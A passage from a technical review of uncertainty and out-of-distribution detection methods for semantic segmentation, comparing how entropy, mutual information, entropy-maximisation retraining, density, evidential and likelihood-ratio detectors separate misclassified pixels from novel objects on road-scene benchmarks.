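| Epistemic score also captures ambiguity | No | Often | No |
| Epistemic score detects the shift | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aleatoric score also detects the shift | Depends on ambiguity in the data | Partially | Mostly not |

The separation worked on artificial shapes but only partly on real images. On the lung nodules, the raters disagreed mostly about borders, and scores meant for epistemic uncertainty often captured that disagreement too. This is evidence against the idea that MI will ignore borders. The street scenes gave better results, but their ambiguity was artificial and covered whole objects, whereas ambiguity in ordinary street scenes is mostly confined to thin lines.

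MI and similar scores detected shifts better than the alternatives on all three kinds of data, and the advantage was larger when the familiar images contained more ambiguity. MI is therefore still a reasonable choice for detecting unfamiliar images. However, the real-image tests scored whole images and used covariate shifts or new varieties of a known class, so they don't show that MI is higher for the pixels of a novel object, such as a crate, than for misclassified pavement pixels.

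Kahl and colleagues also tested which scores found badly segmented images. Predictive entropy did better than average on familiar data, as one would expect if mistakes come from both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. But the best score depended on what caused the mistakes. Scores for epistemic uncertainty did better still on lung nodules, and scores for aleatoric uncertainty did better still on street scenes.

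### High recall and weak detection

Two recent studies seem to disagree about whether uncertainty can be used to find misclassified pixels. Some and Namboodiri report that entropy detects them with high recall. Rey and colleagues found that common uncertainty scores had limited success with individual pixels but were much better at identifying poorly segmented images.

The table shows Some and Namboodiri's results for Cityscapes, using entropy from a single prediction. They set each image's threshold at the point where the share of flagged pixels changed most. The last column follows from the other three.

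| Network | Pixels flagged | Mistakes caught | Flagged pixels that were mistakes | All pixels that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN | 29% | 97% | 17% | 5.0% |
| OneFormer | 19% | 85% | 16% | 3.6% |
| SegFormer | 13% | 90% | 21% | 3.0% |

Recall was high, but the model had correctly classified about four in five of the flagged pixels. Stricter thresholds helped only modestly. When Some and Namboodiri flagged at most 5% of each image, SegFormer's precision rose to 37% and its recall fell to 64%.

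Rey and colleagues instead plotted precision against recall, using PASTIS, a set of satellite images of French farmland with 18 crop classes, and ForTy, a global dataset for mapping forest types. A precision-recall curve shows when many of the alarms are correctly classified pixels, which recall alone leaves out. Results like those in the table could therefore be reported as high recall in one study and weak detection in the other. The studies also used different networks and kinds of image. Rey and colleagues found that the choice of network mattered more than the choice of score, and on PASTIS a transformer clearly outperformed two convolutional networks.

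Averaging explains why whole images can be easier to judge than individual pixels. In SegFormer's results, about 21% of flagged pixels were wrong, compared with 0.3% of the rest. If these rates held in every image, an image with 5% of its pixels flagged would have about 1.3% of its pixels wrong, and one with 30% flagged would have about 6.5% wrong. The score would correctly identify the worse image, even though most of the flagged pixels in both were correct. Rey and colleagues found this kind of relationship between an image's average uncertainty and its mIoU.

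However, the average doesn't show where in the image a mistake is or what caused it. A heavily flagged street scene might contain a crate or just many distant poles.

In both studies, disagreement was worse at finding mistakes than entropy or the maximum softmax probability. With dropout samples from SegFormer, Some and Namboodiri measured an AUROC of 0.92 for entropy and 0.85 for mutual information. With OneFormer, the values were 0.87 and 0.67. Rey and colleagues found that the variance between ensemble members performed poorly, although the ensembles segmented the images more accurately than single networks.

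A low score for mistakes would be an advantage in a novelty detector, provided that novel objects still scored high. Neither study included novel objects. The closest test was Rey and colleagues' search for noisy patches, where entropy did better than the maximum softmax probability, although it had done worse at detecting mistakes. But when they calculated precision, they left out noise-free pixels that the network had misclassified with high uncertainty, because they did not want to penalise a score for being high on a mistake. This was sensible for their purpose, but it excluded the pixels that a novelty detector would wrongly flag as novel.

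### Should a monitor tell mistakes from novelty?

Jaeger and colleagues argue that a monitor meant to catch wrong predictions should be tested on whether it catches them. Most studies of novelty detection state this purpose but measure whether a score can identify images from another dataset. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. An alarm is of little use when the classifier correctly labels an ape of a breed missing from its training data. If the classifier mistakes a familiar ape for a bear, an alarm would be useful, but the usual novelty test counts it as a false alarm.

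A novel object always gets a wrong label, so a monitor for misclassifications should flag it too. It also covers misclassified known objects in dangerous places. Labelling a pedestrian as road is at least as serious as labelling a crate as road, and the decision to brake does not depend on whether the object belonged to the training classes.

If all failures count equally, the overall result can hide a monitor's failure to detect novel pixels. In the image with 83,800 misclassified known pixels and 2,517 novel pixels, a monitor that flagged every misclassified pixel and no novel ones would catch 97% of all failures but miss every unknown obstacle. Jaeger and colleagues recognise a similar problem in their own tests, so they excluded mistakes on known classes when they measured performance on new classes.

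Distinguishing misclassified known pixels from novel objects is useful when they call for different responses. If pixels are misclassified at the blurred border between another car and the road, a planner can leave a slightly wider margin around that car, but a crate in the lane may require the vehicle to stop or change course. During development, misclassified people in rare poses call for more labelled images of people, whereas a new kind of vehicle may need a new class. The distinction may matter less in a hospital, since a clinician can redraw a bad outline whatever caused it.

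Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner distinguish how likely the network is to make a mistake from whether an input belongs to the training distribution. Their detector, which uses the network's features, still gave high scores to some known objects that the network had mislabelled, such as fences, poles and cyclists. They count these as false alarms, whereas by Jaeger and colleagues' standard, flagging a mislabelled cyclist would be a success.

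A car's planner can hardly avoid ranking its alarms, because there are so many. If it slowed down for every uncertain pixel, it would slow down on almost every street, since Some and Namboodiri's thresholds flagged 13% to 29% of the pixels in ordinary Cityscapes images. But novelty is an imperfect basis for ranking them. A mislabelled cyclist in the lane is more urgent than an unfamiliar sculpture behind a fence, so the ranking also has to account for where the flagged region is and whether the car could hit it.

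## Methods that separate error from novelty

A planner can rank alarms better if the detector identifies which ones come from unfamiliar objects. An ordinary network's class probabilities are not always enough for this, because misclassified pixels from known classes can have the same probabilities as pixels from novel objects. Some methods retrain the network so that novel objects get different probabilities. Others measure novelty from the network's internal features, or combine such a measure with a score for likely mistakes.

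### Training for high entropy

In their 2020 paper on entropy maximisation, Chan and colleagues keep entropy as the score and change the network that produces it. Ordinary training leaves the response to a crate undetermined, so they add photographs of unrelated objects, called proxy outliers, to stand in for the unknown. For a pixel in one of these photographs, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{out}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c .$$

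This loss is lowest when every one of the *K* classes has probability 1/*K*, which is also where entropy peaks. Known pixels keep the usual cross-entropy loss $\ell_{\text{in}}$. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two averages,

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\overline{\ell_{\text{in}}} + \lambda\,\overline{\ell_{\text{out}}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.9 .$$

If a proxy pixel gets the same probabilities as the crate in the earlier examples, 98% for road and the rest spread over 18 classes, its loss is 6.4, against a minimum of 2.9. The slope of the loss with respect to each raw score is $p_c - 1/K$, so the slope for road is 0.93, and training lowers that score. Maximising the entropy directly would give a slope of only 0.13, which would shrink to zero as the probability of road approached 100%. Both objectives have the same optimum, but the chosen loss acts far more strongly on confident mistakes, which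 entropy misses.

The proxies come from COCO, a large collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Chan and colleagues excluded every image that contained a Cityscapes class, such as a person or a car, which left 46,751. They took a fully trained DeepLabv3+ network and trained it for four more epochs, each with all 2,975 Cityscapes training images and 297 random COCO images. The network therefore saw at most 1,188 proxy images, less than 3% of those available.

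The table gives average precision (AP) and FPR95, in percent, for three scores on this kind of network. The Fishyscapes images are 30 Cityscapes scenes with pasted objects.

| Score | Lost and Found AP | FPR95 | Fishyscapes AP | FPR95 | Cityscapes mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, ordinary training | 46 | 35 | 28 | 18 | 90 |
| MC dropout | 55 | 21 | 26 | 23 | 88 |
| Entropy, after retraining | 76 | 9 | 81 | 5 | 89 |

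This comparison tests sampling more fairly than SegmentMeIfYouCan, which ran dropout on a weaker network than the one it used for maximum softmax probability. Here dropout beat plain entropy on Lost and Found but did slightly worse on the pasted objects. Retraining beat both by a wide margin and needs only one prediction per image.

The gain also appears on RoadAnomaly21. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) lists an AP of 85.5% for the retrained network, whereas plain entropy reached 30.0% in the comparison by Brosch and colleagues.

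Segmentation accuracy fell by only one point on DeepLabv3+. On DualGCN, a weaker network, it fell from 80% to 76%, while average precision on Lost and Found rose from 36% to 51%.

Retraining could also help to separate novelty from error. On Lost and Found, it raised the median normalised entropy of hazard pixels from 0.29 to 0.59 and lowered that of road pixels from 0.02 to 0.01. A value of 0.59 corresponds to almost six equally likely classes. For a known pixel on a border, the probability is usually split between two classes, and an even split gives only 0.235. If most mistakes on known pixels involve two or three plausible classes, a threshold above the entropy of an even three-way split would exclude those mistakes. But Lost and Found labels only the road and the hazards on it, so these results do not show what happened to mislabelled fences, poles and cyclists.

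### Filtering out false detections

The retrained network still gives some ordinary pixels high entropy, so Chan and colleagues add a filter. They group connected flagged pixels into segments and compute 83 numbers for each one. These include the mean and variance of the entropy, the segment's size, the ratio of its interior to its boundary, its position in the image and the classes predicted around it. A logistic regression uses these numbers to estimate the probability that the segment touches a novel object, and the system discards segments that probably do not.

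The table gives the errors on Lost and Found, with a threshold *t* on normalised entropy.

| Method | False detections | Missed objects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy, *t* = 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Retraining only, *t* = 0.6 | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Filter only, *t* = 0.3 | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Retraining and filter, *t* = 0.3 | 290 | 308 | 598 |

Combining the filter with retraining cuts the total by 52%. The filter alone cuts it by 43% and retraining alone by 24%, so most of the improvement is possible without proxy outliers. The filter makes a low threshold practical. At 0.3, plain entropy misses only 218 objects but raises 7,349 false detections. The filter reduces the false detections to 412 but misses 84 more objects. With the filter, retraining removes another 122 false detections and barely changes the number of missed objects.

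These figures are probably optimistic. To test each segment, Chan and colleagues trained the regression on all the other segments from the same Lost and Found test images. Many of those images are frames from the same few recordings, so the regression could be trained on a crate in one frame and tested on the same crate in the next. The scoring is also lenient, because a detection counts as correct if it touches a single pixel of a hazard. The regression also needs labelled examples of novel objects, which plain entropy does not.

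A filter trained to predict mistakes does not separate them from novelty. In *Detection and Retrieval of Out-of-Distribution Objects in Semantic Segmentation*, Oberdiek, Rottmann and Fink (2020) used similar measurements to predict how well each segment overlaps the true object, training only on known classes. They applied a Cityscapes network to about 2,100 images from A2D2, a German dataset that also covers motorways and countryside. Among large objects, segments with a low predicted overlap covered 77.3% of the tractors, a class absent from the network's training data. These segments also covered a fairly high share of trucks, which are a Cityscapes class, and 16.2% of the "road blocks", mostly motorway barriers.

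Oberdiek and colleagues sort these detections by cropping each suspicious segment and computing its features with a network pretrained on ImageNet. Similar objects form clusters, with tractors close to trucks. A person can then look through the clusters and decide which are new classes and which are familiar objects that the segmentation network handles badly. This works for selecting images to label, but human review is too slow for use in a moving car.

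### How much depends on the proxies

Some classes in the test data also appear in COCO, although Chan and colleagues stress that their test objects come from separate datasets. The Fishyscapes objects come from Pascal VOC, whose 20 classes all exist in COCO. COCO also has ten animal classes, and animals are the only anomalies in 59 of the 100 RoadAnomaly21 images. Chan and colleagues note that the proxies include cats, which share visual features with the dogs in the test data. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning what such objects look like.

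Overlap between the COCO proxies and the test objects cannot fully explain the gains. The crates and pallets in Lost and Found have no COCO class, yet AP there rose by 30 points. The gain on RoadObstacle21 was about as large as on RoadAnomaly21. The network seems to learn something that applies to objects unlike the proxies. One could test this directly by leaving all animals out of the proxies, retraining the network and measuring AP on the animal images again.

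The wrong proxies can make detection worse. Before turning to COCO, Chan and colleagues used the void regions of Cityscapes, which contain objects outside the training classes. Retraining on these regions helped the network find other void objects in Cityscapes, but on Lost and Found, AP dropped from 46% to 17% because the entropy of many ordinary pixels also rose. They attribute this to a lack of variety in the void regions. The prior network's results in Fishyscapes suggest that void pixels can be useful for some methods.

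Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner object to proxy outliers in principle, because choosing any set of them requires assumptions about which anomalies a car will meet, and even a varied set may not cover the real ones. Suitable outliers are also hard to obtain for LiDAR.

### Density in feature space

A detector that uses no proxies can examine the features in the network's last hidden layer, before the final step turns them into class probabilities. Suppose the features *z* of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, and all *K* classes are equally common. The density of the features and the probability of class *c* are then

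$$p(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} p(z \mid c), \qquad p(c \mid z) = \frac{p(z \mid c)}{\sum_{k} p(z \mid k)} .$$

The class probability depends only on how the classes compare with one another. If *z* is far from all of them, every $p(z \mid c)$ is tiny, but the class probability doesn't show this because it is normalized across the classes.

In an example with a single feature, each class has a standard deviation of 1, with cars centred on 0 and road on 4. A pixel at 2 is halfway between them, so each class gets a probability of 50%. Its density is about a quarter of the density at the centre of either class. A pixel at −4 is almost certainly a car according to the class probabilities, but its density is about 3,000 times lower than at the centre. Entropy therefore flags the pixel at 2 and misses the one at −4, which density ranks as more unusual.

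Xia and Bouganis (2022) write in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), a method by Mukhoti and colleagues, models the features with Gaussians, as the Mahalanobis score does. Such a system can use feature density to detect novel inputs and entropy to measure doubt between classes.

Feature density fails to flag a novel object whose features are familiar, like the dogs that Li and colleagues could not separate from cats. Density can also be low for a known object in an unusual state. The features of a person in a rare pose may lie in a sparse region between "person" and "rider", so the person's pixels would look novel even though they belong to a known class.

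The Gaussian assumption may also cause errors. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Neural Network Latent Space Uncertainty*, Arnez, Radermacher and Terrier compared how well a Mahalanobis distance and the entropy of the features across 32 dropout samples recognised whole images from dirty cameras. Entropy reached an AUROC of 0.946 and the distance 0.769, and they attribute the difference to the Gaussian assumption. However, there were only 120 validation images, the detectors were trained on labelled examples of dirty images, and dirt on a lens is covariate shift.

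### Votes between mixture models

Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner build their LiDAR detector on GMMSeg, a segmentation method that describes each class by a mixture of Gaussians in a 32-dimensional feature space. They use two Gaussians per class and treat the mean and variance of each as uncertain. At test time they draw 20 versions of the full set of Gaussians from the posterior. Each version assigns the pixel to the class with the highest density there, and the score is the entropy of the 20 assignments, which is zero when they are all the same.

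The table shows some of their results on SemanticKITTI, in percent.

| Score | AUROC | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy, deep ensemble | 73.0 | 16.1 | 76.5 |
| GMMSeg, entropy without sampling | 87.6 | 26.1 | 48.8 |
| Vote entropy, 20 sampled mixtures | 91.1 | 37.7 | 40.1 |

Most of the gain in AUROC over the ensemble comes from GMMSeg itself, which computes class probabilities from densities but still uses entropy as the score. Sampling adds more to AP. It also takes little extra compute, because the large network runs once and only the Gaussians vary.

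The votes measure disagreement about the class, so, like other sampling methods, they can miss novel objects that lie beyond the known classes. In the example with cars at 0 and road at 4, every sampled mixture would probably vote "car" for the pixel at −4, and the vote entropy would be zero even though the density there is very low. The score works if novel objects tend to fall between classes rather than beyond them. Known objects that the network mislabels can also fall between classes, which may be why some fences, poles and cyclists received high scores.

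### Evidence for each class

Evidential networks are designed to distinguish a conflict between classes from a lack of evidence for any of them. Brosch and colleagues compute an uncertainty that depends only on the total evidence across classes. With 19 classes, a pixel on the border between a car and the road might have 95 units of evidence for each. Both classes then get a probability of about 46%, but the uncertainty is only 0.09, compared with 1 for a pixel with no evidence.

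A misclassified pixel can have low or high uncertainty. If the network confidently mistakes pavement for road, the uncertainty is low and the detector correctly treats the pixel as familiar. If the network finds little evidence for a cyclist in an odd position, the uncertainty is high, as it would be for an unknown object such as a crate. The formula separates ambiguity from lack of evidence, and a network can lack evidence for rare examples of a known class.

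Brosch and colleagues train mainly with a loss equal to $1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the average probability of the correct class. They derive it as a Wasserstein distance, which here measures how much probability must move from the other classes to the correct one. Used alone, it gave an AP of 39.7% on RoadAnomaly21 and 47.5% on Lost and Found, compared with 33.4% and 25.7% for the more common squared error. They argue that squared error pushes predictions closer to certainty than the Wasserstein loss does. Yet both losses are lowest when the correct class has all the evidence, so the formulas alone do not explain the difference. Neither loss determines how much evidence the network finds for an object absent from training. On RoadObstacle21, all eleven weightings of the loss gave a worse FPR95 than plain entropy.

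Kim, Jo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask only whether a pixel is familiar. For each pixel, a network outputs a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over a single probability. Its parameters *α* and *β* act as evidence for "familiar" and "unfamiliar", and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)} .$$

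With *α* = *β* = 1, meaning no evidence either way, the variance is 0.083. With *α* = 20 and *β* = 1 it drops to 0.002. But *α* = 1 and *β* = 20 also gives 0.002, so a pixel with strong evidence of being unfamiliar has the same variance as one with strong evidence of being familiar. The score only works if training gives novel objects little evidence on both sides. Kim and colleagues try to achieve this by training with pasted COCO objects. However, the loss they published for this is always zero, because it takes the larger of zero and a number that cannot be positive, so their code presumably uses a different one.

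The method was added to RPL, an existing detector that also trains on COCO outliers. AP rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on three of four validation sets and fell by 0.6 on the fourth. FPR95 improved on two and worsened on two. The abstract mentions misclassified regions, but the results cover only separating known from novel pixels.

### A likelihood ratio learned from pasted objects

A density model of familiar features contains no information about what novel features look like. Hölle and colleagues therefore use the likelihood ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, where $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ is the density of a feature vector *x* among known pixels and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ is its density among novel ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on this ratio catches at least as many novel pixels as any other test on *x* with the same false-alarm rate.

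Estimating either density is hard, because *x* has 1,024 dimensions. A classifier offers a way around this. Let *O* be 1 for a novel pixel and 0 for a known one. Bayes' rule turns each density into a probability:

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{P(O=1\mid x)\,p(x)\,/\,P(O=1)}{P(O=0\mid x)\,p(x)\,/\,P(O=0)} .$$

The overall density *p*(*x*) cancels. If training uses equal numbers of known and novel pixels, *P*(*O* = 1) and *P*(*O* = 0) cancel too, which leaves

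$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \frac{P(O=1\mid x)}{P(O=0\mid x)} .$$

An ordinary two-class classifier can learn the right-hand side. Let *h* be the probability of "novel" that it gives at *x*. Its average cross-entropy loss there is proportional to

$$-p_{\text{out}}(x)\log h - p_{\text{in}}(x)\log(1-h) .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to *h* to zero gives $p_{\text{out}}(x)/h = p_{\text{in}}(x)/(1-h)$, so the loss is lowest when $h/(1-h)$ equals the likelihood ratio. A 90% predicted chance that a pixel is novel therefore corresponds to a ratio of 9. If known pixels outnumber novel ones by 99 to 1 in training, every ratio changes by a factor of 99, so the ranking stays the same.

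No one can sample from the true $p_{\text{out}}$, because it would have to cover every object outside the training classes. Hölle and colleagues train on Cityscapes images with COCO objects pasted in as proxies, so the guarantee applies only to those proxies. An ordinary classifier may still be very confident about a crate whose features resemble neither Cityscapes nor the pasted objects, despite having no data in that part of feature space.

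They deal with this by making the classifier evidential. It outputs evidence $e_1$ for "novel" and $e_0$ for "known", and the score becomes

$$\frac{e_1 + 1}{e_0 + 1} .$$

With evidence of 200 and 10, the score is 18, close to the plain ratio of 20. With evidence of 0.2 and 0.01, the plain ratio is still 20, but the score is 1.2. Where the classifier has learned little, the score stays near 1, which is still well above the score of an ordinary road pixel, for which the evidence for "known" is large.

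To illustrate the effect, Hölle and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier on two overlapping bell curves centred at −0.4 and 0.4. Far from the data, the ordinary classifier became confident and the evidential one did not. High confidence is correct there, since one curve is about 120 times as high as the other at *x* = 6, though Hölle and colleagues call the ordinary classifier overconfident. The evidential classifier's caution helps only if the training outliers are unrepresentative of the real ones, which is not the case in this toy problem.

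The table compares the two classifiers on the road data, with AP followed by FPR95 in percent. Road Anomaly is an older dataset than RoadAnomaly21.

| Test set | Ordinary classifier | Evidential classifier |
|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 92.6 / 7.7 | 94.2 / 5.8 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 86.6 / 0.5 | 91.1 / 0.2 |
| Lost and Found, without children and bicycles | 73.7 / 6.6 | 80.9 / 1.2 |
| Road Anomaly | 91.3 / 5.9 | 93.0 / 4.8 |
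| Fishyscapes Static | 92.9 / 1.2 | 95.4 / 0.5 |
| Average | 87.4 / 4.4 | 90.9 / 2.5 |

The evidential version gained most on Lost and Found, whose boxes and pallets differ most from the COCO objects. This supports the argument for caution and is evidence that the choice of proxies limits the ordinary classifier.

Even the ordinary classifier did far better than the entropy and sampling scores from 2021. Much of the improvement probably comes from the features, which both classifiers take from DINOv2, a large vision model trained without labels on other images. Those images may include objects that do not appear in the Cityscapes training data.

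Hölle and colleagues describe their average FPR95 of 2.5% as the lowest among leading methods. Their table lists an average of 3.52% for UNO, a competing method, but the four UNO results in the table average 2.4%. The evidential classifier averages 2.8% on the same four datasets. The claim to the lowest average is therefore doubtful, although the comparison does not show which approach is better because UNO was trained on more data.

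The likelihood ratio has one advantage for separating novelty from error, because its training treats every Cityscapes pixel as known, including those that a segmentation network would mislabel. The classifier thus learns directly that a hard-to-recognise cyclist is not novel, which entropy training does not teach. Rare known objects are still hard to separate from novel objects unlike the proxies, since both score near 1 when there is little evidence either way. The detector also tends to miss familiar parts of novel objects, such as the tyres of unknown vehicles, because cars have tyres too.

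### Treating both as reasons to reject

Gudovskiy, Okuno and Nakata (2023) see no need to separate error from novelty. In *Concurrent Misclassification and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation via Energy-Based Normalizing Flow*, they argue that mistakes and novel objects share a cause, training data that do not represent the input well. They call only correctly classified pixels "in-distribution" and put everything else into one negative class.

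Their detector, FlowEneDet, runs on top of a finished segmentation network. It is a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns a complicated distribution into a simple one. If the flow maps *z* to *u*, the likelihood of *z* is

$$\log p(z) = \log p(u) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial u}{\partial z}\right| ,$$

where the last term corrects for stretching. If the flow doubles a single number, for instance, the density at *z* is twice the density at *u*. FlowEneDet takes two numbers derived from the pixel's energy score, with the network's features as context. It models the distribution of these numbers for correct pixels and for negative ones, then uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that a new pixel is negative. The negative examples come from void regions and from training pixels that the network got wrong, so it needs no outside images.

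Gudovskiy and colleagues test the detector on mistakes as well as on novel objects, which few other road studies do. But the detector only indicates whether to trust the label, so a planner that receives an alarm cannot distinguish a mislabelled cyclist from an unknown object.

Xia and Bouganis reach a similar position for whole images and show why a better novelty detector can be a worse monitor. They trained a classifier on 200 ImageNet classes and used iNaturalist photographs of plants and animals as novel images. Energy beat the maximum softmax probability at telling novel images from known ones, but was no better at telling novel images from correctly classified ones. Its advantage came from giving misclassified known images scores closer to those of correctly classified ones. This helps separate error from novelty, but a monitor that should reject both would catch fewer errors if it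 used energy.

### Combining two scores under stated costs

Xia and Bouganis make the trade-off explicit with costs. Accepting a correct prediction costs nothing, accepting a misclassified known image costs *β*, and accepting a novel image costs 1 − *β*, where *β* is between 0 and 1. The goal is a low average cost among the accepted images. For any given acceptance rate, the best policy is to reject the images with the highest expected cost,

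$$\beta\,P(\text{misclassified} \mid x) + (1-\beta)\,P(\text{novel} \mid x) .$$

Suppose one image has a 30% chance of being a misclassified known object and no chance of being novel. Another has a 5% chance of being misclassified and a 10% chance of being novel. If both failures are equally harmful (*β* = 0.5), the expected losses are 0.15 and 0.075, so the system should reject the first image before the second. If missing a novel object is four times as harmful as misclassifying a known one (*β* = 0.2), the expected losses are 0.06 and 0.09 and the order reverses, so no single fixed score can rank the images correctly in both cases.

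In practice these probabilities are unknown, partly because nobody knows how often novel images will occur. Xia and Bouganis instead combine two scores with a rule called SIRC (Softmax Information Retaining Combination). The main score $S_1$ is the maximum softmax probability or the negative entropy, and it should be low for mistakes and novel images alike. The second score $S_2$ comes from the features. One option is the sum of their absolute values, and another is based on how much of the feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. $S_2$ should be low for novel images and roughly the same for correct and incorrect known ones. The combined confidence is

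$$C = -(S_1^{\max} - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-b(S_2 - a)}\right),$$

where $S_1^{\max}$ is the highest possible value of $S_1$. With *μ* and *σ* as the mean and standard deviation of $S_2$ on known images, they set *a* = *μ* − 3*σ* and *b* = 1/*σ*.

For a typical known image, $S_2$ equals *μ* and the bracket is 1.05, so the ranking follows the softmax score almost exactly. When $S_2$ is six standard deviations below the mean, the bracket is 21. A typical known image with a top probability of 70% has *C* = −0.32, while a novel image with a top probability of 98% and an $S_2$ that low has *C* = −0.42. The system therefore rejects the novel image first, although the softmax score alone would have ranked it as much safer.

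If the top probability is exactly 1, the rule's first factor is zero and *C* takes its highest possible value, whatever $S_2$ is. Rounding to 1, which Jaeger and colleagues found in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, could therefore hide a novel object completely. The formula also does not include how harmful different errors are, so engineers who consider novel objects especially dangerous would have to adjust *a* and *b* themselves, for example by raising *a* so that $S_2$ takes effect sooner.

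Xia and Bouganis report that SIRC consistently matched or beat the softmax baseline at rejecting both misclassified and novel images across a range of ImageNet-scale datasets and convolutional networks, while existing novelty detectors did not. They tested whole images, so its performance on individual pixels is an open question. SIRC also only accepts or rejects an input, so a planner that responds differently to mistakes and novel objects would need to keep the scores $S_1$ and $S_2$ separate.

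### Which tests include mistakes

Only two of the studies in the table test whether a detector finds misclassified known inputs.

| Work | Outliers used in training | Treatment of misclassified known inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues (2020) | COCO | Counted as known |
| Shojaei Miandashti and Brenner | None | Counted as known, with a few examples shown |
| Brosch and colleagues | None | Counted as known |
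| Kim and colleagues | COCO | Counted as known |
| Hölle and colleagues | COCO | Counted as known |
| Gudovskiy and colleagues | Void regions and misclassified training pixels | Tested as mistakes to detect |
| Xia and Bouganis | None | Tested as mistakes to detect, on whole images |

The last two aim to separate both kinds of failure from correct predictions, so a good result does not require novel inputs to rank above mistakes. A more direct test would take one set of street scenes, discard the correctly classified pixels of known classes, and compute the AUROC between the novel pixels and the misclassified known ones.

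Engineers can run part of this test without any novel objects. Xia and Bouganis suggest checking on known validation images that $S_2$ does not distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones. The same check would work for density, vote entropy or the likelihood ratio on pixels. If a score is clearly higher on misclassified fences and cyclists than on correctly classified ones, it responds to error as well as to novelty.
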